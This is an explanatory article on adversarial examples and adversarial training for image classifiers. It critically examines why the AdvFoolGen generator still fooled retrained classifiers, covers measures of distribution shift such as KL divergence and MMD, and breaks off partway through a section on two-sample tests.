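# Distribution shift between sets of adversarial examples, and why adversarial training can fail because of it

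## What does it mean to train a classifier on adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, with or without ordinary data. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still ranks it as the most effective defence. A known weakness is that a classifier trained to resist one collection of adversarial examples may fail on another that the same procedure produced on a different occasion. The two collections can follow different probability distributions, and what a defender can do about that depends on why they differ.

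A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A neural network computes a score for each possible label, converts the scores to probabilities and returns the most probable label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the network's error on x when the correct label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. This is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is the direction that increases the loss fastest, and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction.

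An attack, meaning any procedure that produces adversarial examples, holds θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. The change must be limited, because an attacker who could redraw the whole picture could turn a picture of a cat into one that really shows a dog. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, use the common form of this limit, a perturbation budget ε that caps the change to each pixel. On MNIST, which consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, researchers often set ε to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, a usual value is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The budget is a rough substitute for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*,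 know of no mathematical distance that accurately measures how similar two images look to a person.

### Three attacks

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

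Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a crude step works by considering a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the effect on the total grows with the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ε = 0.25 changes the total by 196m. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. At ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

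Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient there and moves each pixel by a small amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and the process repeats from the new point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and, when training on CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 within a budget of 8. Because the start is random, two runs on the same image and model generally give different adversarial examples, even when both raise the loss by about the same amount.

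FGSM and PGD compute a new gradient for every image. An alternative is to train a generator, a second neural network that takes an image and outputs an adversarial version of it. Baluja and Fischer (2017) built an early one in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*. They froze the classifier's parameters and trained the generator to stay close to the original image while making the classifier return a label the attacker chose. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) added a third network, a discriminator that learns to tell altered images from real ones. Their generator outputs a perturbation, and its training loss has three parts. The first falls as the target classifier's output moves towards the attacker's label, the second falls as the discriminator classifies the altered image as real, and the third penalises perturbations above a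 chosen size. After training, the generator needs no access to the classifier and produces 1,000 examples in under a hundredth of a second.

The generator is fast, but it has learned the weak points of one particular network. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it was trained on, but on 15.7% against a second classifier with the same architecture and different initial weights. Researchers use the term "transfer" for success against a classifier that the generator wasn't trained on.

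### Two defences

Suppose a defender has a classifier with parameters θ₀ and runs an attack on it once over the training images. The result is an adversarial set. In fixed-set retraining the defender stores this set and trains on it, usually mixed with the original images:

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), with every x′ᵢ computed against θ₀

The stored images stay fixed while θ changes. Apart from the unusual source of the data, this is ordinary training, and it takes little more compute.

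Online adversarial training has a different objective, which Mądry and colleagues put in its standard form:

minimise over θ the expected value of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that most increases a given model's loss, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current model, replaces the images with their adversarial versions, updates θ by one gradient step and discards the adversarial versions. When the same image comes up again, PGD starts from a new random point and runs against a different model, because θ has changed.

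Each update treats the adversarial images as constants, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, so they rely on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a model using FGSM, weighting clean and adversarial loss equally and continually regenerating the adversarial examples. The error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size had almost no effect, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the benefit came from the choice of direction. They also noted that the derivative of the sign function used in FGSM is either zero or undefined, so gradient descent on this objective cannot account for how the attack will change in response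 to an update.

Online training takes a lot of compute because every training step includes a whole attack. Language models need even more. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of attacking the latest version of the model at each step, and explains that searching over words is much harder than searching over pixels. A stored set of adversarial examples is appealing because it avoids running a new attack at every step.

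### The induced distribution

An attack on a given model turns one distribution of inputs into another. If we draw a labelled image at random from the data, apply the attack, and keep the original label, the resulting pair follows the induced distribution. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) defines this distribution for each step t of online training, when the parameters are θₜ. The distribution depends on the parameters because PGD uses the model's gradient to determine the direction in which the pixels move, and that gradient changes with θ.

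Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, shows how adversarial examples depend on the model's parameters. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. FGSM is exact in this case. It lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by ε in images of class +1, and raises the same pixels by ε in images of class −1. Suppose one pixel with a positive weight is on average 0.1 brighter in class +1. With ε = 0.25, and ignoring the ends of the brightness scale, that pixel is on average 0.4 darker in class +1 in the stored adversarial set. Retraining on this set pushes the pixel's weight down, perhaps below zero. If the weight becomes negative, an attack on the new model raises the pixel in class +1, where the old attack lowered it. The two adversarial versions of any one image then differ by 0.5 at that pixel, although only the parameters have changed, not the original data or the attack method.

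*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, and counts adversarial attacks as one case. In its notation, Risk(θ₁, D(θ₀)) is the average loss of a model with parameters θ₁ on the distribution that θ₀ induces. Fixed-set retraining makes this quantity small. But an attacker who can study the retrained model inflicts Risk(θ₁, D(θ₁)), which the online objective addresses.

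If the attack always found the true maximum, the second number could never be lower than the first, because the stored perturbations are within the budget and the attacker can still use them. Real attacks only approximate the maximum, so the order can reverse. Tramèr and colleagues examined an image classifier adversarially trained with a one-step attack. A one-step attack computed against that classifier produced an error rate of 26.6%, while examples transferred from an undefended model produced 36.3%. The training had made the one-step attack less able to find the maximum. An attack computed against the final, defended model (a fresh attack) is therefore a demanding test only if it is also strong.

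### How a second adversarial set can differ from the first

An attack run is one execution of an attack. Two runs of the same attack can produce different sets of adversarial examples for three separate reasons, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing these reasons.

The random seed may differ while the target model stays the same, so that PGD starts from different random points or a generator receives different random noise. Goodfellow (2019) observes in *A Research Agenda* that attack procedures are often random and that each implicitly defines a distribution of adversarial inputs. Two PGD sets that differ only in seed are therefore two samples from the same distribution. Training a new generator from another seed is less clear-cut, since the two generators may have different output distributions. In both situations the difference is due to chance alone, unlike in the other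 two cases.

Two sets of adversarial examples may come from different stages of training. A generator has different parameters after thirty passes through the data than after twenty, and a classifier in training induces a new distribution of adversarial examples at every update. These changes are partly random, but they also have a direction, because training moves the parameters towards a goal.

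Finally, someone may recompute the attack against the retrained model. The adversarial set then changes because the defender retrained the model, as the attacker looks for whatever errors remain. No number of samples from the old attack would reveal this shift. Online adversarial training recomputes the attack on a small scale at every step, so the model and the attack change together.

Experiments easily mix these causes. *AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020) reports its generator's fooling ratio, the share of attacked images whose predicted label differs from the prediction on the original. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 68.5% to 78.36%, depending on how many epochs (passes through the data) the generator had completed. But each epoch's test also used new noise, so the range reflects changes in both the training stage and the random seed. A fresh attack normally uses a new seed too. To attribute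 a difference to the defence, an experimenter needs several runs against the unchanged model as a baseline, and a measure of the distance between sets.

### Adversarial inputs as distribution shift

Most machine learning assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed. Goodfellow's 2019 article describes most attacks as violating the "identically distributed" part, because the model is trained on the natural distribution and the attacker supplies test inputs from a different one. Adversarial training addresses this violation but not violations of independence. An attacker who can choose which inputs to send can try ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, then send that image repeatedly. If the classifier has a 2% error rate, finding such an image takes about 50 attempts on average, and the error rate over 10,000 inputs is then about 99.5%.

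Ge and colleagues make the argument in statistical terms, treating adversarial examples as a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. If the defender knew the test distribution and had enough samples from it, the best course would be to train on those samples. Training on adversarial examples approximates this. But the defender is "always one step behind", because the attacker moves second, finds the errors of the newly trained model and shifts the test distribution again.

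This is hard to dispute as a description of fixed-set retraining, but it is less clear that it must hold for every defence. Mądry and colleagues point out that if a model has a small loss for *all* perturbations within the budget, no attack within that budget can succeed, even one chosen after the model is fixed. However, nobody had reached a loss that small except on easy data. Their own CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, and its robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

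Tramèr and colleagues treat each adversarial set used in training as a sample from a source distribution, and a future attacker's set as a sample from a target distribution. They then use a theorem from the study of models that must work on data from a new source to show that a model that resists the training attacks has bounded error on the future attack, provided that the future attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training. The theorem covers only attackers who cannot see the model's parameters, so it does not apply to an attacker who recomputes the attack directly on the defended model.

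## Can a retrained classifier be fooled by later output of the same generator?

In 2020, Ding and two colleagues at Arizona State University reported that images from their generator, AdvFoolGen, still fooled a classifier after they had retrained it on AdvFoolGen images. They attributed this to a shift between adversarial sets, arguing that images from different epochs of the generator's training follow different distributions, so a classifier that has learned one set has no protection against the next. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out several simpler ones.

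### How AdvFoolGen makes an image

AdvFoolGen takes the three colour channels of an ordinary image plus a fourth channel of random grey noise with values between 0 and 0.1. An encoder network turns this input into a mean μ and a spread σ, which define a normal distribution over a latent space, the network's internal code for images. The program draws a random code from that distribution, a step called resampling, and a decoder network turns the code into a new three-channel image. Because both the noise channel and the resampling are random, the same input image gives a different output each time.

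The training loss is a weighted sum of four parts:

L = α·L_re + β·L_S + γ·L_GAN + λ·L_af, where the weights add up to 1

L_re is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution, which measures how far apart they are. It keeps the codes for different images in the same general region. L_S is the straight-line distance between the original image and the generated one. L_GAN falls as a discriminator network classifies generated images as real. The discriminator gets five updates for every update of the generator. L_af, the fooling loss, depends on the labels the target classifier gives the generated images. Ding and colleagues do not report the weights they used.

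The fooling loss is the unusual part. Other attacks of this kind push an image towards one wrong class, whereas AdvFoolGen uses the two classes that the classifier considers least likely. The aim is to place images near the boundary between those two classes, where ordinary images rarely fall. The printed formula is

L_af = −[ log H(P(x′), t₁) + log H(P(x′), t₂) ]

where P(x′) is the classifier's output for the generated image, t₁ and t₂ are the two target classes, and H is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. Since training minimises the loss, the minus sign would push the image away from both classes. It is probably a misprint. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, used the same expression for a single least likely class, with a plus sign.

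Even with the sign corrected, minimising the formula would push images away from the boundary and well inside one of the two classes. If the classifier splits its probability evenly between the classes, both cross-entropies are 0.69 and their logarithms add up to −0.73. If it gives one class 99% and the other 1%, the cross-entropies are 0.01 and 4.6, and their logarithms add up to −3.1, which is a lower loss. Minimising the sum of the cross-entropies without taking logarithms would have pushed images towards the boundary. Either the code differed from the formula, or the images reached the boundary for some other reason.

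AdvFoolGen also has no perturbation budget. L_S penalises distance from the original, but a lower fooling loss can offset a larger penalty. Ding and colleagues left out the cap because, they argue, a strict limit confines adversarial examples to a small region that a defender can easily learn. The resulting images keep the colours and some of the shapes of the originals, but the changes are obvious. Ding and colleagues place them between adversarial examples and "fooling images", which look like noise to a person but which a classifier labels confidently.

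The 2020 version described AdvFoolGen as a black-box attack, one that needs no knowledge of the target network. This seems to conflict with the loss, because training the generator on L_af in the ordinary way requires passing gradients through the target classifier. In the abstract of the 2021 workshop version, Ding and colleagues instead called it a "generative attack model", though they still wrote that it needs no access to the target's parameters or gradients.

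### Fooling ratios before and after the defences

Ding and colleagues mainly attacked VGG-19, a standard image network they had trained on CIFAR-10 to 92.42% accuracy on clean test images. They compared AdvFoolGen with FGSM and four other attacks. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in smaller steps. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each step and looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a change that is both small and effective. GAP, the generator designed by Poursaeed and colleagues, rescales its output to stay within a fixed limit, usually 10 on the scale of 0 to 255.

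A second set of experiments used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and a ResNet18 network with an accuracy of 72.3%. The table gives fooling ratios in per cent and shows ranges for AdvFoolGen because its ratio varied with the epoch of the generator.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | TinyImageNet, retrained | TinyImageNet, adversarially trained |
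|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.82 | 9.76 | 35.9 | 30.8 | 49.37 |
| I-FGSM | 99 | 8.22 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 48.74 |
| DeepFool | 99 | 9.87 | 26.5 | 29.2 | 47.36 |
| C&W | 100 | 9.2 | 41.25 | 30.04 | 48.61 |
| GAP | 82 | 8.91 | 9.04 | 34.09 | 33.76 |
| AdvFoolGen | 68.5–78.36 | 27.3–58.1 | 59.56–65.26 | 43.1–57.2 | 54.6–61.0 |

AdvFoolGen was the weakest of the six attacks against the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, but by far the strongest after the classifier was retrained. Ding and colleagues concluded that the initial fooling ratio is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is, and that C&W in particular overfits the network it was computed against.

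The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, partly because the classifier gets 27.7% of clean images wrong, so the other attacks' ratios were unlikely to fall much below 30%. Counting an answer as correct when the right label is among the classifier's top five guesses, Ding and colleagues found ratios of 24.8–33.2% for AdvFoolGen after retraining and 12.8–18.3% for the others.

They also tried retraining on images after reducing the number of brightness levels or applying JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, AdvFoolGen's ratio after these defences was between 24.44% and 52.82%, while every other attack stayed below 20%. On TinyImageNet, AdvFoolGen's ratio was 40.3–66.4% after brightness reduction and 42.1–63.9% after JPEG compression. FGSM's ratios, 51.92% and 54.18% respectively, fell within those ranges.

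AdvFoolGen did better against adversarial training than against retraining on a stored set, which is odd because adversarial training is normally the stronger defence. Ding and colleagues say they followed the method of Mądry and colleagues, but give neither the perturbation budget nor the number of attack steps, so the reason is hard to find. One possibility is that adversarial training prepared the network for small changes to each pixel, and AdvFoolGen makes large ones.

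### Why the classifier got an eleventh class

A defender who retrains on generated images has to label them. Ding and colleagues tried three ways of labeling them on CIFAR-10. They first gave each generated image the label of its original, so an altered horse was still labeled a horse. They then added ten new classes, one for the altered version of each original class, for a total of 20. Finally, they put all generated images into a single new class, for a total of 11.

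The retrained network was only about 25% accurate on generated test images with original labels or with 20 classes, and its accuracy on ordinary images dropped significantly. With 11 classes, it was about 95% accurate on generated test images and 88.05% accurate on ordinary ones. Ding and colleagues therefore used the 11-class network for all AdvFoolGen results after a defence.

Adding an eleventh class for the generator's output changed what the fooling ratio measures. Before retraining, an image fools the classifier if it gets a different label from the original image. After retraining, it fools the classifier if the classifier doesn't put it in the eleventh class. A generated horse that the retrained network labels "horse" therefore counts as a success for the attack, although most people would call that label correct. Ding and colleagues do not report how many of the undetected images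 got their original label. AdvFoolGen's fooling ratio fell from around 70% to between 27.3% and 58.1%, but the figures before and after retraining measure different things.

The undefended network already gave between 21.6% and 31.5% of the generated images the same label as their originals (100% minus the initial fooling ratios). After retraining with the original labels, accuracy was about 25%, so the network had learned almost nothing from the correctly labelled images. A network that fails to learn its training set will also do badly on the next set, whether or not the distribution has shifted.

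### An uneven comparison with other attacks

In July 2020 the same three researchers, Thakur, Ding and Li, published a companion study of retraining, *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they report the retrained classifier's accuracy on adversarial test images from the original attack, and the fooling ratio when they attacked the retrained classifier again.

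The accuracies were 90.24% for FGSM, 90.13% for DeepFool, 90.8% for C&W and 91.09% for GAP. Subtracting these from 100% gives 9.76%, 9.87%, 9.2% and 8.91%, the same as the "retraining" figures in the AdvFoolGen study. The companion study names a slightly different network, VGG16, but four matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence. The low figures for the other attacks therefore seem to be error rates on adversarial examples that Thakur and colleagues had generated against the classifier before retraining it.

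The second attack gave very different results. DeepFool and C&W each fooled the retrained classifier on 99% of images, and FGSM fooled it on 44.72%. Thakur and colleagues explain that these attacks could use the retrained network's gradients. Only GAP's rate stayed low, at 13%, apparently because nobody had trained a new generator against the retrained classifier. If the AdvFoolGen study had used these numbers, DeepFool and C&W would have scored well above AdvFoolGen.

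GAP was also an easy attack to learn. Poursaeed and colleagues designed versions that produce a different perturbation for each image, but Thakur and colleagues used the version that produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. A classifier trained on 50,000 of these images has only one pattern to learn, whereas AdvFoolGen's changes differ from one image to the next. The comparison with GAP therefore shows that a varied attack is harder to learn than a fixed one, but not that a shift between epochs was responsible for the difference.

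### Did the change of epoch cause the failure?

Ding and colleagues trained the generator until it was fairly stable and then used images from different epochs. Images from four epochs show visibly different alterations of the same originals. In a two-dimensional plot of the classifier's internal features, C&W examples cluster in one small region, while AdvFoolGen images are spread between the classes. The AdvFoolGen images from two epochs overlap only partially. Ding and colleagues also estimated the distributions of the encoder's means and variances at several epochs and found that these distributions differed. On their poster for the 2021 workshop, they describe varying the training epoch as the way to generate diverse sets.

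The best evidence for their explanation is the difference between two results that they don't compare. If the retrained network puts about 95% of generated test images in the eleventh class, only about 5% of those images fool it, yet the reported fooling ratio is 27.3–58.1%. Both figures can be right if the 95% comes from the same epochs as the training images and the higher fooling ratios come from other epochs. In that case, changing the epoch raised the fooling ratio by at least 22 percentage points. But this interpretation is a guess, because Ding and colleagues never say which epochs they used for training and testing.

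Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain a range of 31 points. The test used 1,000 generated images, and with a sample of that size a ratio of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Part of the range may come from differences in the generator's strength between epochs, since the ratio varied by ten points even against the undefended classifier. A generator that is stronger at epoch 300 will fool more classifiers of every kind, including those never trained on its earlier images.

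Ding and colleagues also predicted that a network trained on images from epoch 120 will be fooled more often by images from epoch 360 than by images from epoch 180. Confirming this would give good evidence that the shift grows as training goes on, but they don't report fooling ratios by distance between epochs. They base the prediction on the estimated distributions moving further apart, which describes the generator's output but doesn't measure the classifier's errors.

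Ding and colleagues attribute the variety of AdvFoolGen's images to the noise channel, the resampling and the epoch, and write that the generator produces a different set every time. But new noise in an unchanged generator only gives a new sample from the same distribution, and a classifier that has learned that distribution should not be fooled by it. They do not report training a second generator from another random seed. They also do not describe training a generator against the retrained classifier, so the result probably does not come from recomputing the attack.

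### Other explanations for the result

The retrained network was trained on far fewer images from AdvFoolGen than from each of the other attacks. Each of the others supplied as many adversarial images as there were originals, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for TinyImageNet. AdvFoolGen supplied 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for TinyImageNet, because Ding and colleagues matched the size of one ordinary class.

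In the companion study, Thakur and colleagues cut the number of GAP images on CIFAR-10 from 50,000 to 9,000. The error rate on old GAP examples rose from 8.9% to 13.4%, and the fooling ratio when they attacked again rose from 13% to 26%. For FGSM, the error rate rose by a similar amount, but the fooling ratio rose only from 44.72% to 47.8%. On TinyImageNet, cutting the number of GAP images from 100,000 to 25,000 made almost no difference. A shortage of images could therefore explain part of AdvFoolGen's advantage. It may explain more than these figures suggest, because varied changes should take more examples to learn than a single pattern. However, 5,000 images were evidently enough for 95% accuracy on at least some generated test images.

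However, as Ding and colleagues added AdvFoolGen images from more epochs to adversarial training, accuracy fell on both the generated images and the originals. They give no figures. If a shift between epochs were the only problem, accuracy on the generated images should have risen, since a network trained on many epochs should do better on a mixture of them. The fall suggests that the network had trouble fitting the images at all, perhaps because it was too small or because the images were hard to tell apart from real ones.

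The original labels may partly explain the classifier's low accuracy. Ding and colleagues argue that each image mixes features of its original class with features of the two target classes, so people would label it inconsistently. They ruled out human labelling for that reason, but did not test the claim on people. If the images really are ambiguous, they have no clearly correct label, and it is doubtful whether answers that differ from the original labels are mistakes.

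AdvFoolGen's lack of a perturbation budget could matter just as much. With a budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, two adversarial versions of an image can differ by at most 16 at any pixel, even if they come from different epochs. Without that limit, AdvFoolGen's output can change much more as training proceeds. The shift between epochs, even if real, may be much smaller for a generator that has to stay close to the original image.

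### Earlier experiments with retrained generators

Other researchers had already tested generators against retrained classifiers, but they changed the generator in a different way. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a generator to turn random noise into universal perturbations, which initially gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an error rate of about 67%. They then alternated for 20 rounds between retraining the classifier on the generator's images and training a generator against the new classifier.

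In every round, the retrained classifier got nearly all of the current generator's images right. Since the generator could produce many different perturbations from different noise, this suggests that new noise alone was not enough to defeat the defence. A generator trained against the retrained classifier still succeeded, though less well. The attack's success fell by 25% between the first round and the last and then levelled off. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) likewise predicts that a model trained on stored universal perturbations will resist only those perturbations.

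Retraining a classifier does not always protect it, even from the old generator. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) reports that a generator's success rate fell only from 75.28% to 62.51% after the classifier was trained for two epochs on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. A generator retrained against that classifier reached 68.72%, only about six percentage points more than the unchanged generator.

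In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) used a generator that draws handwritten digits from scratch. Their method is the closest to AdvFoolGen, because its generator also has no perturbation budget. In each round they took the same pretrained generator, tuned it for 5,000 steps against the current classifier, and added 80,000 of its images to a growing training set. They then trained the classifier on the whole set until its accuracy was almost 100%. After 30 rounds, more than 80% of the images from a newly tuned generator could still fool the classifier.

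A shortage of images probably doesn't explain this result, since each round used 80,000 new ones. Dunn and colleagues also checked labels by asking people to identify digits from an attack on another classifier. About 80% of the answers matched the intended digit, so some of the apparent successes may be badly drawn digits. For comparison, they ran an older attack that searches for inputs to a fixed generator, and adversarial training quickly defeated it. This suggests that the newer attack stayed effective because its generator was tuned against the retrained classifier. The comparison doesn't show whether a generator that was never tuned against the retrained classifier could also fool it at a later epoch.

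### An experiment that would separate the causes

To answer that question, an experimenter could train several generators from different seeds against the same undefended classifier, with a fixed perturbation budget, and save each one at several epochs. The experimenter would then retrain the classifier on images from one generator at epoch 120, using the original labels after people had checked them. The last step would be to test the retrained classifier on four kinds of images, all made from photographs outside the training set.

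| Test images | What a high fooling ratio would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same generator, epoch 120, new noise | The classifier did not learn the distribution it trained on |
| Same generator, epoch 360 | The generator changed during training |
| Another generator with a new seed, epoch 120 | Separate training runs produce different distributions |
| New generator trained against the retrained classifier | The attacker found errors that remained after retraining |

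The baseline is the set of images generated at epoch 120 with new noise. If these fool the classifier as often as images from epoch 360, a shift between epochs does not explain its errors. If images from a generator trained with another seed fool it as often as images from another epoch, the cause may be ordinary variation between generators rather than the direction of training. The experiment should also test every set on the undefended classifier and on a classifier retrained on an unrelated attack, to account for some generators being stronger than others. Repeating the experiment with 5,000 and 50,000 training images, and with larger and smaller perturbation budgets, would show how much each factor contributes.

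## How is the difference between two adversarial sets measured?

Ding and colleagues also argued for their explanation statistically, by estimating how far AdvFoolGen's internal distributions had moved between epochs. They reported KL divergences in the tens of billions. To judge those figures, a reader needs to know what KL divergence measures and how well anyone can estimate it from a finite number of examples.

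### Measures of difference

Suppose the images in one adversarial set follow a distribution P with density p, and those in another follow Q with density q. A density is high where examples are common and low where they are rare. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(p/q) over examples from P, measured in nats, where p and q are the probability densities of P and Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and it has no upper limit. It is infinite if P gives some probability to a region where Q gives none. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value. For example, if P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2, KL(P‖Q) is 0.32 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.81 nats.

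Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

Total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0 to 1. If we pick one of the two sets by tossing a fair coin and draw a random example from it, the best possible guess about which set the example came from is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

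Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares examples directly, without densities. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two examples are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width s determines how fast it falls. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent examples from P, and y and y′ are independent examples from Q. If P and Q are equal, two examples from different sets are as similar on average as two from the same set, and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case. To estimate it, one replaces each expected value with an average over pairs, leaving out the pairs that match an example with itself. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which proposes a defence built on distances between distributions,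 gives this as the reason for using MMD. Its theory uses the L1 divergence, which is twice the total variation distance and has no unbiased estimator.

A KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose two normal distributions have the same standard deviation and their means are 0.1 standard deviations apart. The KL divergence is half the square of that gap, or 0.005 nats. The total variation distance is 0.04, so the best guesser names the right distribution for a sample 52% of the time. Now suppose the same shift occurs independently in each of the 3,072 values that make up a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). KL divergences add up over independent dimensions, which gives 15.36 nats. The total variation distance rises to 0.994 and the best guesser is right 99.7% of the time, so a shift that is almost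 undetectable in one value is obvious in the whole image. Real pixels are far from independent, though. If all 3,072 values were copies of one number, the KL divergence would still be 0.005 nats.

MMD values are even harder to interpret on their own because they depend on the kernel's width. For the one-dimensional pair, MMD² is 0.0019 with a Gaussian kernel one standard deviation wide and 0.0001 with a kernel ten times wider.

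KL divergence also ignores how far apart the examples are. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out that any invertible transformation of the data leaves KL divergence unchanged, and that it can be large even when the examples differ very little. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one distribution's examples must move to turn it into the other. If two attack runs alter the same photographs, the Wasserstein distance between their distributions, measured by the largest pixel change, is at most twice the perturbation budget, but the budget sets no limit on the KL divergence.

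### Estimating a density from samples

The formula for KL divergence needs p and q, but an experimenter has only samples. A kernel density estimate, also known as a Parzen window, fills that gap. In one dimension, we place a bell curve of width h on each of the N samples, add up the curves and divide by N:

p̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/(h√(2π))) exp( −(x − xᵢ)² / 2h² )

We do the same for the second set to get q̂. We then estimate the KL divergence by averaging ln(p̂/q̂) over all samples from the first set.

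The result can depend heavily on the width h, called the bandwidth. A large h smooths both estimates until they look alike, while a small h reduces each to narrow spikes with almost no density between them. Suppose a sample from the first set is far from all others, and its nearest neighbour in the second set is at distance r. If the sets are the same size, that sample contributes about r²/(2h²) nats to the average. For r = 1, the same sample contributes about 50 nats when h = 0.1 and 5,000 nats when h = 0.01.

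Evaluating p̂ at the samples that produced it also makes the divergence estimate too high, because each sample sits on top of its own bump, which raises p̂ but not q̂. If both sets contain 10,000 points from the same standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, the true divergence is zero. But a point's nearest neighbour in the other set is typically more than 10 units away, so with h = 0.1 the estimate is more than 5,000 nats. Leaving out each point's own bump, or evaluating both densities at fresh samples, avoids this problem.

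These problems are worse in high dimensions, where the samples are spread thinly, so experimenters often reduce the number of dimensions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from the data and finds the direction in which the data vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variation at right angles to those already found. Keeping the first few directions gives a short list of numbers for each example. If both sets go through the same projection, the KL divergence cannot increase, so any difference that remains is real, though other differences may be lost. This guarantee fails if experimenters run PCA separately on each set, because the two sets are then projected onto different axes. Each analysis also subtracts its own set's average, which removes any difference between the means.

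Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analyse an alternative that needs no bandwidth. For each sample in the first set, it compares the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set with the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the other. Where the other set's neighbours are much further away, q must be lower than p. Zhao and Lai prove that this estimator's worst-case error is close to the lowest possible. For distributions on a bounded region with densities that stay above some minimum, the worst-case mean squared error shrinks at roughly N^(−2/d) in d dimensions, once d is above two. Halving the typical error then takes about 2^d times as many samples, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. At 3,072 dimensions the factor has 925 digits. A particular pair of image sets may be much easier than the worst case,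 because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and images therefore vary less. But no estimator works uniformly well for all continuous distributions, and the experimenter seldom knows how much easier a particular pair is.

### Testing for a difference without measuring it

Showing that two distributions differ is easier than measuring how much they differ. A two-sample test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution and measures how unlikely the data would be under that assumption.

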